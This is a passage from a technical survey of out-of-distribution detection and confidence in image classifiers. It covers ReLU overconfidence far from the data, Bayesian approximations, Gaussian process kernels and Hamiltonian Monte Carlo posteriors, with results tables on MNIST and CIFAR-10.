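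A model may also capture differences that don't matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each breed of dog is a hundred times rarer than each breed of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will then make every dog look less familiar than any cat, even if the user only wants to detect animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

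A better model of the training data can be a worse detector. In another example by Li and colleagues, familiar values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct density for the familiar values has an AUROC of about 86%, because it contains no information about where the unfamiliar values lie and is also low for values far below 0. A badly wrong model centred far to the left has an AUROC of about 92%, because its density falls as values rise and the unfamiliar values happen to be mostly higher. In practice, Li and colleagues found that making Gaussians fit ImageNet features less well improved their detection of ImageNet-OOD.

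Generative models can also help detect unfamiliar images without using density. In the Omniglot experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues rejected characters that their digit models could not reproduce closely. But this works only if the models fail to reproduce unfamiliar images, and a more capable model may reproduce them well. Li and colleagues added noise to photographs of textures and used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, to restore them. The model had been trained only on ImageNet, yet it often reconstructed the textures accurately. Its loss, which should have been higher on unfamiliar images, was a very poor way to detect them.

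## Inputs far from the training data

Every test image so far has had pixel values between 0 and 1, which limits how far it can be from the training digits. A network also accepts values outside that range. Hein and colleagues proved what happens to confidence as those values grow in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), such as the LeNet in their experiments. A ReLU adds a constant, the bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs to get a number t, and outputs max(0, t).

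### Why confidence approaches one

A ReLU is either on, when it passes t along unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed biases, so the ten logits are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant:

z(x) = Vx + c

When a unit switches, V and c change. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and c. The regions are convex, meaning a straight line between any two points in a region never leaves it.

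Now multiply every pixel of an image x by a growing factor a. The inputs ax lie on a straight line, and a line that has left a convex region cannot return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of digit k is

zₖ(ax) = a(vₖ · x) + cₖ

where vₖ is the row of V for that digit. The digit with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, and the softmax turns its growing lead into a probability that approaches one.

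With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference between the logits. If that difference is 0.2a + 0.1, the confidence is about 0.57 at a = 1, 0.89 at a = 10 and 0.99996 at a = 50. Temperature scaling slows this rise but doesn't prevent it. With a temperature of 10, the confidence reaches 0.99996 at a ≈ 505 instead of 50.

The argument fails if two digits tie for the largest slope. Such ties occur only in a negligible set of directions unless two rows of V are identical. Hein and colleagues think identical rows are hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. The output would be constant throughout an outer region if every unit in some layer were off there, because V would then be zero.

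A related result in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) is that the outputs of very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent become linear along any direction from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) distinguishes this result, which describes what training converges to, from the argument from regions, which describes what the architecture can represent.

Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which behave differently. Their logits are weighted sums of exp(−γ × squared distance) over the training images. Far from all of these images, every term is nearly zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each digit gets a probability of about 10%.

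### Scaled noise and a training remedy

To measure how far from the training data an input must be to produce high confidence, Hein and colleagues found the smallest factor by which they had to multiply images of uniform noise for the network's confidence to reach 99.9%. The median over 10,000 trials was only 1.5 for the ordinary MNIST network, and between 8.1 and 28.1 for networks trained on colour photographs.

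Scaling an image usually makes it invalid, because some pixels exceed 1. But when Hein and colleagues moved the scaled noise images back into the valid range, the MNIST network still gave 98.7% of them more than 95% confidence. Scaling can therefore lead to valid images that wrongly get high confidence, even though the theorem requires unbounded inputs.

Their remedy is to train the network on batches that are half ordinary digits and half blurred noise. For the noise, the loss is lowest when the network gives all ten digits equal probability. In the stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), they first adjust each noise image to raise the network's confidence, as in the test described earlier but with 40 steps instead of 200. They then train the network to be uncertain about these harder images. The table gives mean confidence in percent.

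| Images | Ordinary training | With noise | With adjusted noise (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST test digits | 99.1 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| EMNIST letters | 82.1 | 78.7 | 75.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 65.4 | 37.3 | 23.9 |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 49.2 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100.0 | 10.2 | 16.2 |

The error on test digits rose slightly, from 0.51% to 0.74% after training with plain noise and to 0.66% with ACET. Training with plain noise was enough to protect the MNIST network against adjusted noise, but a CIFAR-10 network trained the same way still had a mean confidence of 98.5% on adjusted noise. ACET lowered that to 11.2%.

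Both kinds of training transferred well to photographs, which the network had never seen, but much less well to letters. ACET raised the AUROC on letters from 88.3% to 91.2%. Some letters look just like digits, and Hein and colleagues found that even among the letters from a to d, those with the highest confidence resembled digits. This can explain some of the remaining confidence, but the mean confidence on letters was still 75.2%, so at least half of the letters must have had a confidence above 50%.

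ACET also pushed the MNIST network's high-confidence region much further away. The median scaling factor rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, which means that the leading logit barely increased as the noise grew brighter. The theorem still held, but the high confidence it predicts appeared only at scaling factors too large to matter in practice for images.

### A Gaussian over the last layer's weights

The theorem applies to a network with one fixed set of weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) examines what changes if the weights are uncertain, even if only in the last layer. It uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior over the weights with a normal distribution centred on their trained values. The covariance Σ is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at that point, so a weight has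 a wide spread if changing it would barely affect how well the network fits the training data. The method can be applied to a network that is already trained.

With two classes, the logit is the product of the last layer's weights and the features φ that the earlier layers compute. If the weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the logit has mean m = μ · φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. Averaging the sigmoid, the two-class form of the softmax, over this distribution gives approximately

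p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to a, for the same reason as the logits. The mean therefore approaches a × m₁ and the standard deviation a × s₁, for some constants m₁ and s₁. Once a is large, the 1 under the square root is negligible and a cancels:

m / √(1 + πv/8) → m₁ / (s₁√(π/8)) ≈ 1.6 × m₁/s₁

The confidence plateaus below one because the uncertainty about the logit grows as fast as the logit. The table continues the example with a mean logit of 0.2a + 0.1 and three different standard deviations.

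| Factor a | Fixed weights | Deviation 0.05a | Deviation 0.2a | Deviation a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.99996 | 0.996 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Confidence can level off at a high value. With a deviation of 0.05a, the limit is 99.8%, which a user would hardly distinguish from certainty. Even with a deviation of 0.2a, confidence rises from 57% to 83% as the image moves away from the data. If the network has no biases, then under the formula confidence rises in every direction where m₁ isn't zero, so the most distant inputs get the highest confidence.

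Kristiadi and colleagues proved an upper bound on the limit that holds in every direction:

sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean weights and λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. The bound is below 100% but can be very close to it. If ‖μ‖ is 1 and λ is 0.01, the bound is about 99.99999%.

A wider prior leads to a wider posterior, which lowers confidence on ordinary digits as well as unfamiliar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width by rewarding accurate predictions on held-out digits and high entropy on uniform noise. The resulting uncertainty therefore depends on the noise images as well as the training digits.

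One test used the two MNIST digits that are hardest to tell apart, along with uniform noise multiplied by 100. The ordinary network had a mean confidence of 99.9% on the digits and 100% on the noise, and its AUROC for separating the two by confidence was 0.2%. With the last-layer approximation, the AUROC rose to 99.6% and mean confidence on the noise fell to 67.5%, but mean confidence on the digits also fell sharply, to 79.4%.

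The proof covers only two classes. Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks for all ten digits, with noise multiplied by 2,000. They compared the last-layer approximation with two that cover every layer. The diagonal version treats all weights as independent, while the Kronecker-factored version allows for correlations between weights in the same layer. They also tried a Gaussian process as the last layer, which corresponds to a linear layer with infinitely many features. All figures are percentages.

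| Method | Digits, confidence | Letters, confidence | Letters, AUROC | Scaled noise, confidence | Scaled noise, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.2 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 98.4 | 70.2 | 92.0 | 99.9 | 9.6 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 84.5 | 54.5 | 87.7 | 84.9 | 53.7 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 92.9 | 58.7 | 89.6 | 55.6 | 97.3 |
| Last-layer Gaussian process | 99.6 | 83.9 | 94.4 | 58.6 | 99.7 |

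Kristiadi and colleagues' last-layer approximation failed on MNIST, although they conclude that all their Bayesian methods perform well far from the data. The approximation's confidence on scaled noise was 99.9%, higher than on real digits. The same method worked almost perfectly with CIFAR-10, where its confidence on scaled noise was 17.4%. All of their Bayesian methods are approximations, so the MNIST failure does not show how an exact posterior over all the weights would behave.

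The table also shows that a method can improve at detecting distant noise without improving much at detecting letters, and vice versa. Kronecker-factored Laplace raised the AUROC on scaled noise from 0.1% to 97.3% but left the AUROC on letters almost unchanged. Last-layer Laplace raised the AUROC modestly on letters but little on noise.

Confidence approaches 50% only if the variance of the logit grows faster than the square of its mean. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, met this condition by adding infinitely many ReLU features through a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. If the variance in the example were 0.04a³, the confidence would be 63% at a = 10 and 56% at a = 50, and would keep falling towards 50%.

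Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, can also stop the logits from growing. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that infinitely wide networks with at least one layer normalisation have bounded outputs at any distance from the training data. Bounded logits prevent confidence from approaching one as inputs move further away, but confidence may still be very high.

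### Ensembles, dropout and mutual information

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extend the analysis to methods that combine several predictions, including ensembles and dropout. They increase one input value without limit and hold the others fixed. In a digit classifier, this would mean brightening one pixel. Each network eventually stays in one of its regions, where its probabilities approach fixed values, so any score calculated from them also approaches a fixed value. They prove this for confidence, predictive entropy, mutual information and the variance of the class probabilities across networks.

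The proof assumes that V has no zero entries in the final region, so that the growing value affects every logit. This assumption can fail, for example where the boundary between two classes runs parallel to the direction of growth. In one of the paper's two-dimensional examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points violated it.

A score that stops changing can still be high. If half of an ensemble's networks settle on 4 and the other half on 9, each with full confidence, the mutual information stays at ln 2, or 0.69, however bright the pixel becomes. If all of them settle on 4, it goes to zero. Entropy can't exceed ln 10, so it has to stop rising somewhere, but nothing in the training determines where. Toure and Stephens point out that the variance of a class probability must vanish as its average approaches 0 or 1, so the networks' logits may also differ greatly without affecting the score.

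Ulmer and Cinà illustrated this with two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all produced open-ended areas of constant uncertainty far from the points. These areas were less apparent with an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its networks to differ.

More recent results are similar. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared two-class models. Its fully connected ReLU networks had low or zero average uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs, however much training data they had. A Gaussian process classifier had high uncertainty on these inputs, which fell as the training set grew. The paper adds that the deep learning methods might do better on other data, such as data with bounded values.

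### Why a letter is not far away

The brightest pixels of an MNIST digit are usually at or near the maximum value of 1, so multiplying the image by a factor a much larger than 1 takes it out of the valid range. A handwritten K has the same range of brightness as a digit and is also mostly empty background. It differs from a 4 in the position of its strokes, which multiplying by a does not change.

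The theorem therefore can't explain why a network is confident about a K. Similarly, a proof that confidence is low at infinite distance wouldn't guarantee low confidence on letters. For valid images, it is more useful to ask how predictions change as the images' content becomes less like the training data.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions tend to be cautious on inputs far from the training data. They compared predictions with the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this solution gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set. On MNIST, that is about 10% for each digit, so the entropy is close to the maximum.

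Their main experiments used eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from other countries. To measure unfamiliarity in images, they trained a simple classifier to tell the training set from the test set, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The unfamiliarity score was the average probability this classifier gave to the correct answer on test images, which was 0.5 if the two sets were indistinguishable and 1 if it could separate them perfectly. For each tested network that was itself a classifier, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each of its predictions and the constant prediction. As unfamiliarity rose, predictions generally moved closer to the constant, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

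As an illustration, Kang and colleagues rotated MNIST images of a 6 further and further, and the average prediction approached 10% for each digit. This average can mislead, because it would also be flat if the network labelled different images as different digits with full confidence. The main experiments avoid this problem because the researchers calculated the divergence for each input before averaging.

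Kang and colleagues attribute the drift toward a constant prediction to a shrinking signal inside the network. Training shapes each layer's weights to respond strongly to the few patterns that matter in the training data. An unfamiliar image matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the biases increasingly determine the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the remaining biases produced almost exactly the constant prediction. They measured the same shrinkage in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

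This is compatible with the theorem. In z = Vx + c, scaling up x makes Vx much larger than the constant c, but an unfamiliar image of ordinary brightness can have a small Vx, so c largely determines z. Suppose the difference between two logits is s × a + 0.1, where a is the factor multiplying the pixels and s is larger the better an image matches the learned patterns. At a = 1, a familiar image with s = 5 gets a confidence of 99.4%, and an unfamiliar one with s = 0.2 gets 57%. At a = 50, the unfamiliar image gets 99.996%. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size, so it doesn't cover this last case.

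The drift can also help in deciding when not to answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so drifting toward it favours abstaining. The networks did abstain more often as images became less familiar.

But some unfamiliar images strengthen the signal. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits to mislead the network, the signal grew stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened with noise that wasn't designed to mislead, when they added speckles to photographs of faces in a test of a network that estimates age. They suspect that the network treated the speckles as wrinkles.

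Their experiments covered only inputs that still had a right answer, so they did not test new classes such as letters. The confidences that Hein and colleagues measured fit a drift toward a constant prediction, since they were lower on letters than on digits and lower still on clothing and photographs. But confidence on letters was still much closer to confidence on digits than to the 10% that a constant prediction would give. This is probably because letters contain many of the strokes a digit network has learned to respond to, so they still produce a strong signal in the network.

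## Whether exact Bayesian inference would notice an unfamiliar input

The dropout, ensemble and variational networks described earlier only approximate the posterior, as does the Laplace method that failed on bright noise. When one of these methods is confident about an unfamiliar image, the approximation may be the cause. This explanation assumes that networks drawn from the exact posterior would agree on digits, because the training data determine their labels, and disagree on everything else.

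D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, question whether exact Bayesian inference would notice an unfamiliar input. They note that researchers who propose a new approximation to the posterior often test it on unfamiliar images, as Louizos and Welling did with notMNIST. But if nobody knows how the exact posterior would do on such a test, the score doesn't show how accurate the approximation is.

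### Two hypotheses that never agree

D'Angelo and Henning's counterexample has only two hypotheses, g and h, whose predictions differ for every possible input. The data come from g and cover a limited range of inputs. Suppose both hypotheses start with a probability of one half, and g gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 while h gives it 0.1. Each training image multiplies the odds in favour of g by nine, so after ten images they are about 3.5 billion to one.

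The posterior now puts almost all its weight on g, so the averaged prediction is almost the same as g's for every input. If g gives a handwritten K a 99% probability of being a 4, the averaged prediction also gives it about 99%. The mutual information is close to zero, even though the inference was exact and the data included no letters.

A neural network can represent many functions that agree on digits but differ on letters, but the posterior may still favor functions that give a letter the same label. Bayes' rule multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability it gives the training labels. If two functions fit the digits equally well, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. Suppose that, among the functions that fit equally well, the prior gives 99% of the probability to those that classify the K as a 4 and 1% to those that classify it as a 9. The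 posterior will then give the label 4 a probability of about 99%.

How exact Bayesian inference responds to a letter therefore depends on the prior over functions. Researchers rarely choose this prior directly. It follows from the network's architecture and the prior over its weights.

### Gaussian processes and their kernels

Exact inference is infeasible for an ordinary network but possible for some infinitely wide ones. If the weights are random and independent, with variances that shrink suitably as the layers widen, then in the infinite-width limit the outputs for any finite set of images follow a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its kernel, k(x, x′), is the prior covariance between the outputs for images x and x′, so k(x, x) is the prior variance of the output for x.

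When the task is to predict a number and the labels have normally distributed noise, matrix algebra gives the exact posterior. With one training image x₁ and a noise variance of s², the remaining variance at another image x is

k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²)

Training reduces the uncertainty at x only to the extent that the kernel correlates x with x₁. The label of x₁ doesn't appear in the formula, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends on the training images but not on their labels.

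A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−distance(x, x′)² / (2l²))

The length scale l sets how quickly the link between two images weakens with distance. The prior variance is 1 everywhere. With l = 1 and s² = 0.02, training on one image reduces the variance to 0.02 at that image, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. With many training images, the variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the density of the training data. D'Angelo and Henning regard this as a sound reason to use the variance to detect unfamiliar inputs, at least when the inputs have few dimensions.

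The kernel of a wide ReLU network offers no such reason. With one hidden layer and no biases, it is, up to a constant factor,

k(x, x′) = |x| |x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

where |x| is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values and θ is the angle between the two vectors. Two properties of the RBF kernel are missing. The prior variance is no longer the same everywhere, because it grows with the square of |x|, and the kernel doesn't simply decrease with distance.

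With a training image of length 1 and the same noise variance as before, the variance after training is again 0.02 at that image, but it is only 0.0002 for a copy at a tenth of the brightness and exactly 0 for a completely black image. The posterior is therefore most certain about the black image, even though it shows no digit. Adding biases would create some uncertainty about the black image, but its prior variance would still be the lowest of any image.

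By contrast, networks with cosine activations, or with radial basis units like those described earlier, can have kernels close to the RBF kernel. A designer could therefore choose an architecture based on the uncertainty it produces.

### Exact inference on points and digits

D'Angelo and Henning first compared these kernels on 20 training points in two clusters on a plane. All the architectures fitted the points well, but their uncertainty elsewhere differed greatly. With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low near the clusters and high away from them, but with a two-layer ReLU network it didn't reflect where the training points were.

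They then checked whether networks of ordinary width behave the same way. They sampled these networks from the posterior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate method. HMC treats a set of weights as the position of a particle that slides over a surface shaped by the posterior. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path for many small steps and then accepts or rejects the end point as the next sample. If it runs long enough, its samples come from the true posterior. Even at moderate widths, the networks' uncertainty resembled that of their infinitely wide counterparts.

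In a harder test, 50 training points formed two concentric rings. A good detector should be uncertain in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. The RBF kernel and a network of radial basis units met this requirement, but ReLU networks did not.

The uncertainty also depended on the prior over the weights. On a one-dimensional problem, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two priors, one of which shrank the variance of the weights as the layer widened. Both versions fitted the data, but their uncertainty away from it was vastly different, so a user could not tell from the fit which level of uncertainty to trust.

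For digits, they split MNIST into five pairs (0/1, 2/3, 4/5, 6/7 and 8/9). For each pair, they trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images labeled −1 or 1 and used the standard deviation of the output as the uncertainty score. The other eight digits served as new classes in the same style of handwriting, and Fashion-MNIST as unrelated images. The table gives averages over the five pairs, in percent.

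| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.4 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.5 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.0 |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 98.9 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Cosine network, large weight variance | 99.0 | 89.5 | 97.3 |

The ReLU kernel, which looked unsuitable on the plane, did as well as the RBF kernel on digits and slightly better on clothing. D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to the RBF kernel working poorly on images. Some unfamiliar images are closer to a training digit, pixel by pixel, than some ordinary test digits are. A short length scale makes the posterior uncertain about those test digits, and a long one makes it certain about the unfamiliar images.

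Brightness may also explain some of the ReLU kernel's success in detecting clothing. A shirt fills more of the frame than a pen stroke, so it usually has a larger |x| and therefore a larger prior variance. The same property would make thin or faint characters harder to detect.

These results suggest that exact inference helps detect unfamiliar inputs but doesn't solve the problem. Its AUROC of 88% on unseen digits is well above chance, but in more than one in ten pairs of a familiar and an unseen digit, the posterior assigned more uncertainty to the familiar one. When D'Angelo and Henning searched two-dimensional slices of image space for the points where the ReLU posterior had the least uncertainty, the images they found barely looked like digits.

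The experiment is a limited test of digit classifiers because it treats the labels as numbers instead of using a softmax, each model learns only two digits, and the results include no ordinary network for comparison. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) give a shorter version of the argument in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* They acknowledge that the computation required restricted their experiments to low-dimensional problems. They add that in published tests, Bayesian networks often detect unfamiliar inputs only slightly better than ordinary ones, and they take this as a sign that approximation isn't the only obstacle.

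D'Angelo and Henning also describe a conflict between using good prior knowledge and detecting unfamiliar inputs. They fitted 35 noisy points from a sine wave with the RBF kernel and with a kernel for repeating patterns. The repeating kernel had about half the error on new points (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty also stayed low far outside the range of the data, because it extends the pattern there. A prior for digits under which a 3 moved sideways is still a 3 would lead to the conflict described earlier between recognising a shifted digit and flagging it as unfamiliar.

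### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on photographs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, provide the best evidence in favour of accurate inference. They ran HMC on a 20-layer residual network trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs, using 512 specialised processors. Three runs produced 720 networks in total and took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training set.

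They compared the averaged prediction of these networks with that of a deep ensemble of 50 networks. They used the confidence of the averaged prediction as the detection score. The unfamiliar images were photographs from CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. The corrupted images were CIFAR-10 test photographs with added noise, blur and similar changes. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers |
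|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 77.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 71.0 | – | – |
| ODIN | – | – | 85.8 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | – | – | 88.2 | 99.1 |

HMC beat the ensemble at detecting both kinds of unfamiliar photograph, so better inference seems to help. The gain was 2.9 points on house numbers but only 0.4 on CIFAR-100, and the detection results have no error bars. The last two rows are specialised detectors that need no posterior. ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters each image before measuring confidence. Both detectors did far better than HMC on house numbers.

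These results don't cleanly test disagreement among the sampled networks, because confidence reflects both doubt about which model is right and ordinary ambiguity in the input. Mutual information measures the disagreement separately, but Izmailov and colleagues didn't report how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. They also replaced the ReLUs with a smoother function to make sampling easier, so their results don't directly contradict what D'Angelo and Henning found for ReLU networks.

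HMC also may not have reached the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between their HMC runs with the variation within each run. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed this check, but some individual weights clearly failed it. The HMC samples are probably still much closer to the posterior than samples from methods that use less computation, and the predictions matter more here than the weights.

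HMC was more accurate than the ensemble on ordinary photographs. On corrupted ones, to the researchers' surprise, it was six percentage points less accurate than the ensemble and no better than a single network. Samplers that need less computation showed a similar pattern. Langevin sampling with momentum and a varying learning rate matched HMC's predictions more closely than the plain Langevin method did, but it was less accurate on corrupted images (76.4% against 78.8%).

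### Weights attached to black pixels

A companion paper explains this weakness with MNIST. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, start from the fact that many pixels near the edge of the frame are black, with a value of zero, in every training digit. In a fully connected network, a unit in the first hidden layer receives

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄

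If pixel k is black in every training image, the term wₖxₖ is zero for all of them, so the training labels contain no information about the weight wₖ. If the prior treats wₖ as independent of the other weights, the posterior for wₖ equals its prior, no matter how many digits the training set contains.

Problems arise only when a test image has a bright pixel in one of these places. Each network drawn from the posterior then multiplies that pixel by a random weight. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 0.1 and a stray stroke gives a value of 1 to 25 pixels that were always black in training. The stroke adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 to the input of every unit in the first hidden layer, and the later layers pass on the effect.

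Ordinary training usually avoids this problem. It looks for a single set of weights, and the usual penalty on large weights pushes wₖ to zero because a nonzero value brings no benefit, so the network ignores the stroke. Without the penalty, wₖ stays at its random starting value.

The same argument applies to any combination of pixels that is constant across the training set. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, for example, the network cannot learn from the data how to respond to a difference between them. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST by looking at the directions in which digits vary least. Along these directions, the HMC weights closely followed the prior, while the weights from ordinary training were near zero. Noise in the 50 directions of least variation reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but hardly affected the ordinary network. In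 the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

A convolutional layer has no weight for any particular pixel, so black edges alone need not leave its weights close to the prior. But each filter covers only a small patch, and some combinations of pixels hardly vary across the patches of all the digits. Weights along those combinations do stay close to the prior.

Izmailov and colleagues tested both kinds of network on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted test digits. On ordinary digits, the Bayesian networks were competitive with an ensemble of ten. With a convolutional network and one choice of prior, their accuracy fell to the level of guessing on brightened or foggy digits, while the ensemble stayed above 90%. The Bayesian networks did best on rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared digits. These changes move the strokes but tend to preserve the relations between neighbouring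 pixels.

To fix this, the researchers used a prior with little variance in directions where the training images hardly vary. The first-layer weights get a normal prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training images, α sets the scale, and ε is very small. With this prior, the fully connected Bayesian network became competitive with the ensemble on corrupted digits. The convolutional network improved little on MNIST until the researchers added another restriction on its weights.

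All of these tests measured accuracy on images that still had a correct label. The random terms could help with detection, because they differ between the sampled networks and can make the networks' predictions disagree. An image with strokes in the corners might therefore have high mutual information. The remedy would remove much of that disagreement, so a prior that helps the network classify corrupted digits could make it worse at flagging them.

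The mechanism probably helps less with letters. A K in the middle of the frame mostly uses pixels that digits also use, so detecting it would require the sampled networks to respond differently to subtler combinations of pixels. The EMNIST conversion enlarges letters, however, so some may reach pixels that MNIST digits leave black. A Bayesian network could then flag those letters because of their size instead of their class.

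### What more training data does

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, and Li and colleagues argue that this rules out using it to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited digits, they argue, the posterior collapses onto one set of weights and the mutual information falls to zero for every image. A letter is still unfamiliar to a network trained only on digits, however many it has seen, so a score that falls to zero in this way can't be measuring unfamiliarity.

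Li and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, built on features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They estimated the posterior over the classifier's weights with the last-layer Laplace approximation. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, approaching that of a classifier with fixed weights.

The two-class formula used earlier for the last-layer method shows the size of the effect. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a mean logit of 3 with a standard deviation of 5, which gives a confidence of 71%. A hundred times as much data typically reduces the standard deviation to a tenth of its value, here 0.5. If the mean stays the same, confidence rises to 94.6%, close to the 95.3% that fixed weights would give.

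But the general claim is too strong, because the posterior contracts only in directions that the training images inform. The weight on a pixel that is black in every digit keeps its prior no matter how many images are added. D'Angelo and Henning note more broadly that disagreement outside the range of the data may persist even with infinite data. They doubt that this disagreement should still count as epistemic uncertainty, since more data of the same kind wouldn't reduce it. Li and colleagues trained only a small linear layer on existing features, which leaves few directions uninformed.

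The results of *Calibrated and uncertain?*, described earlier, fit part of each argument. More data reduced the Gaussian process classifier's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, but the ReLU networks had hardly any uncertainty on those inputs to begin with.

In digit experiments so far, detection has improved with more training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares a LeNet trained in the ordinary way with 500 networks drawn from an approximate posterior, using 500, 1,000 and 5,000 MNIST training images. The unfamiliar images included Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

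| Training images | Score | Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | Kuzushiji-MNIST | notMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Entropy, ordinary network | 52.4 | 14.5 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| 500 | Entropy, Bayesian network | 83.1 | 99.1 | 75.3 | 85.7 |
| 500 | Mutual information | 81.6 | 93.9 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| 1,000 | Entropy, ordinary network | 68.0 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| 1,000 | Entropy, Bayesian network | 84.6 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 90.6 |
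| 1,000 | Mutual information | 84.0 | 95.3 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| 5,000 | Entropy, ordinary network | 79.3 | 71.7 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| 5,000 | Entropy, Bayesian network | 94.2 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 93.2 |
| 5,000 | Mutual information | 93.8 | 99.5 | 95.1 | 92.9 |

The Bayesian network did better in every entropy comparison. With 500 training images, the ordinary network usually ranked Omniglot characters as more certain than digits. Some of the Bayesian advantage may come from better classification, since the Bayesian network was 92.6% accurate with 500 images and the ordinary one 84.2%. With 5,000 images, the accuracies were 97.9% and 97.0%, yet the Bayesian network still led by at least 10 points on every set.

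Bayesian scores weren't better in every comparison. Raina and Schmah also measured the distance from an image's logits to those of nearby training digits. With 500 training images, the ordinary network's version of this score did better than the Bayesian version on Omniglot and notMNIST. The best score on average was a Bayesian one that also included the distance to each class. It used logits averaged over the 500 networks, so disagreement among the networks affected it only indirectly, when large logits for different digits cancelled out.

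Mutual information, which directly measures disagreement between a Bayesian network's samples, was usually a slightly worse detector than the entropy of their averaged prediction. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images and a prior based on a network trained on ImageNet, it was barely better than chance at detecting photographs of textures. Its AUROC was 56.4%, compared with 96.9% for the Bayesian network's entropy and 95.9% for an ordinary network's entropy. A Bayesian network can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs well even when its samples disagree little more on them than on familiar ones.

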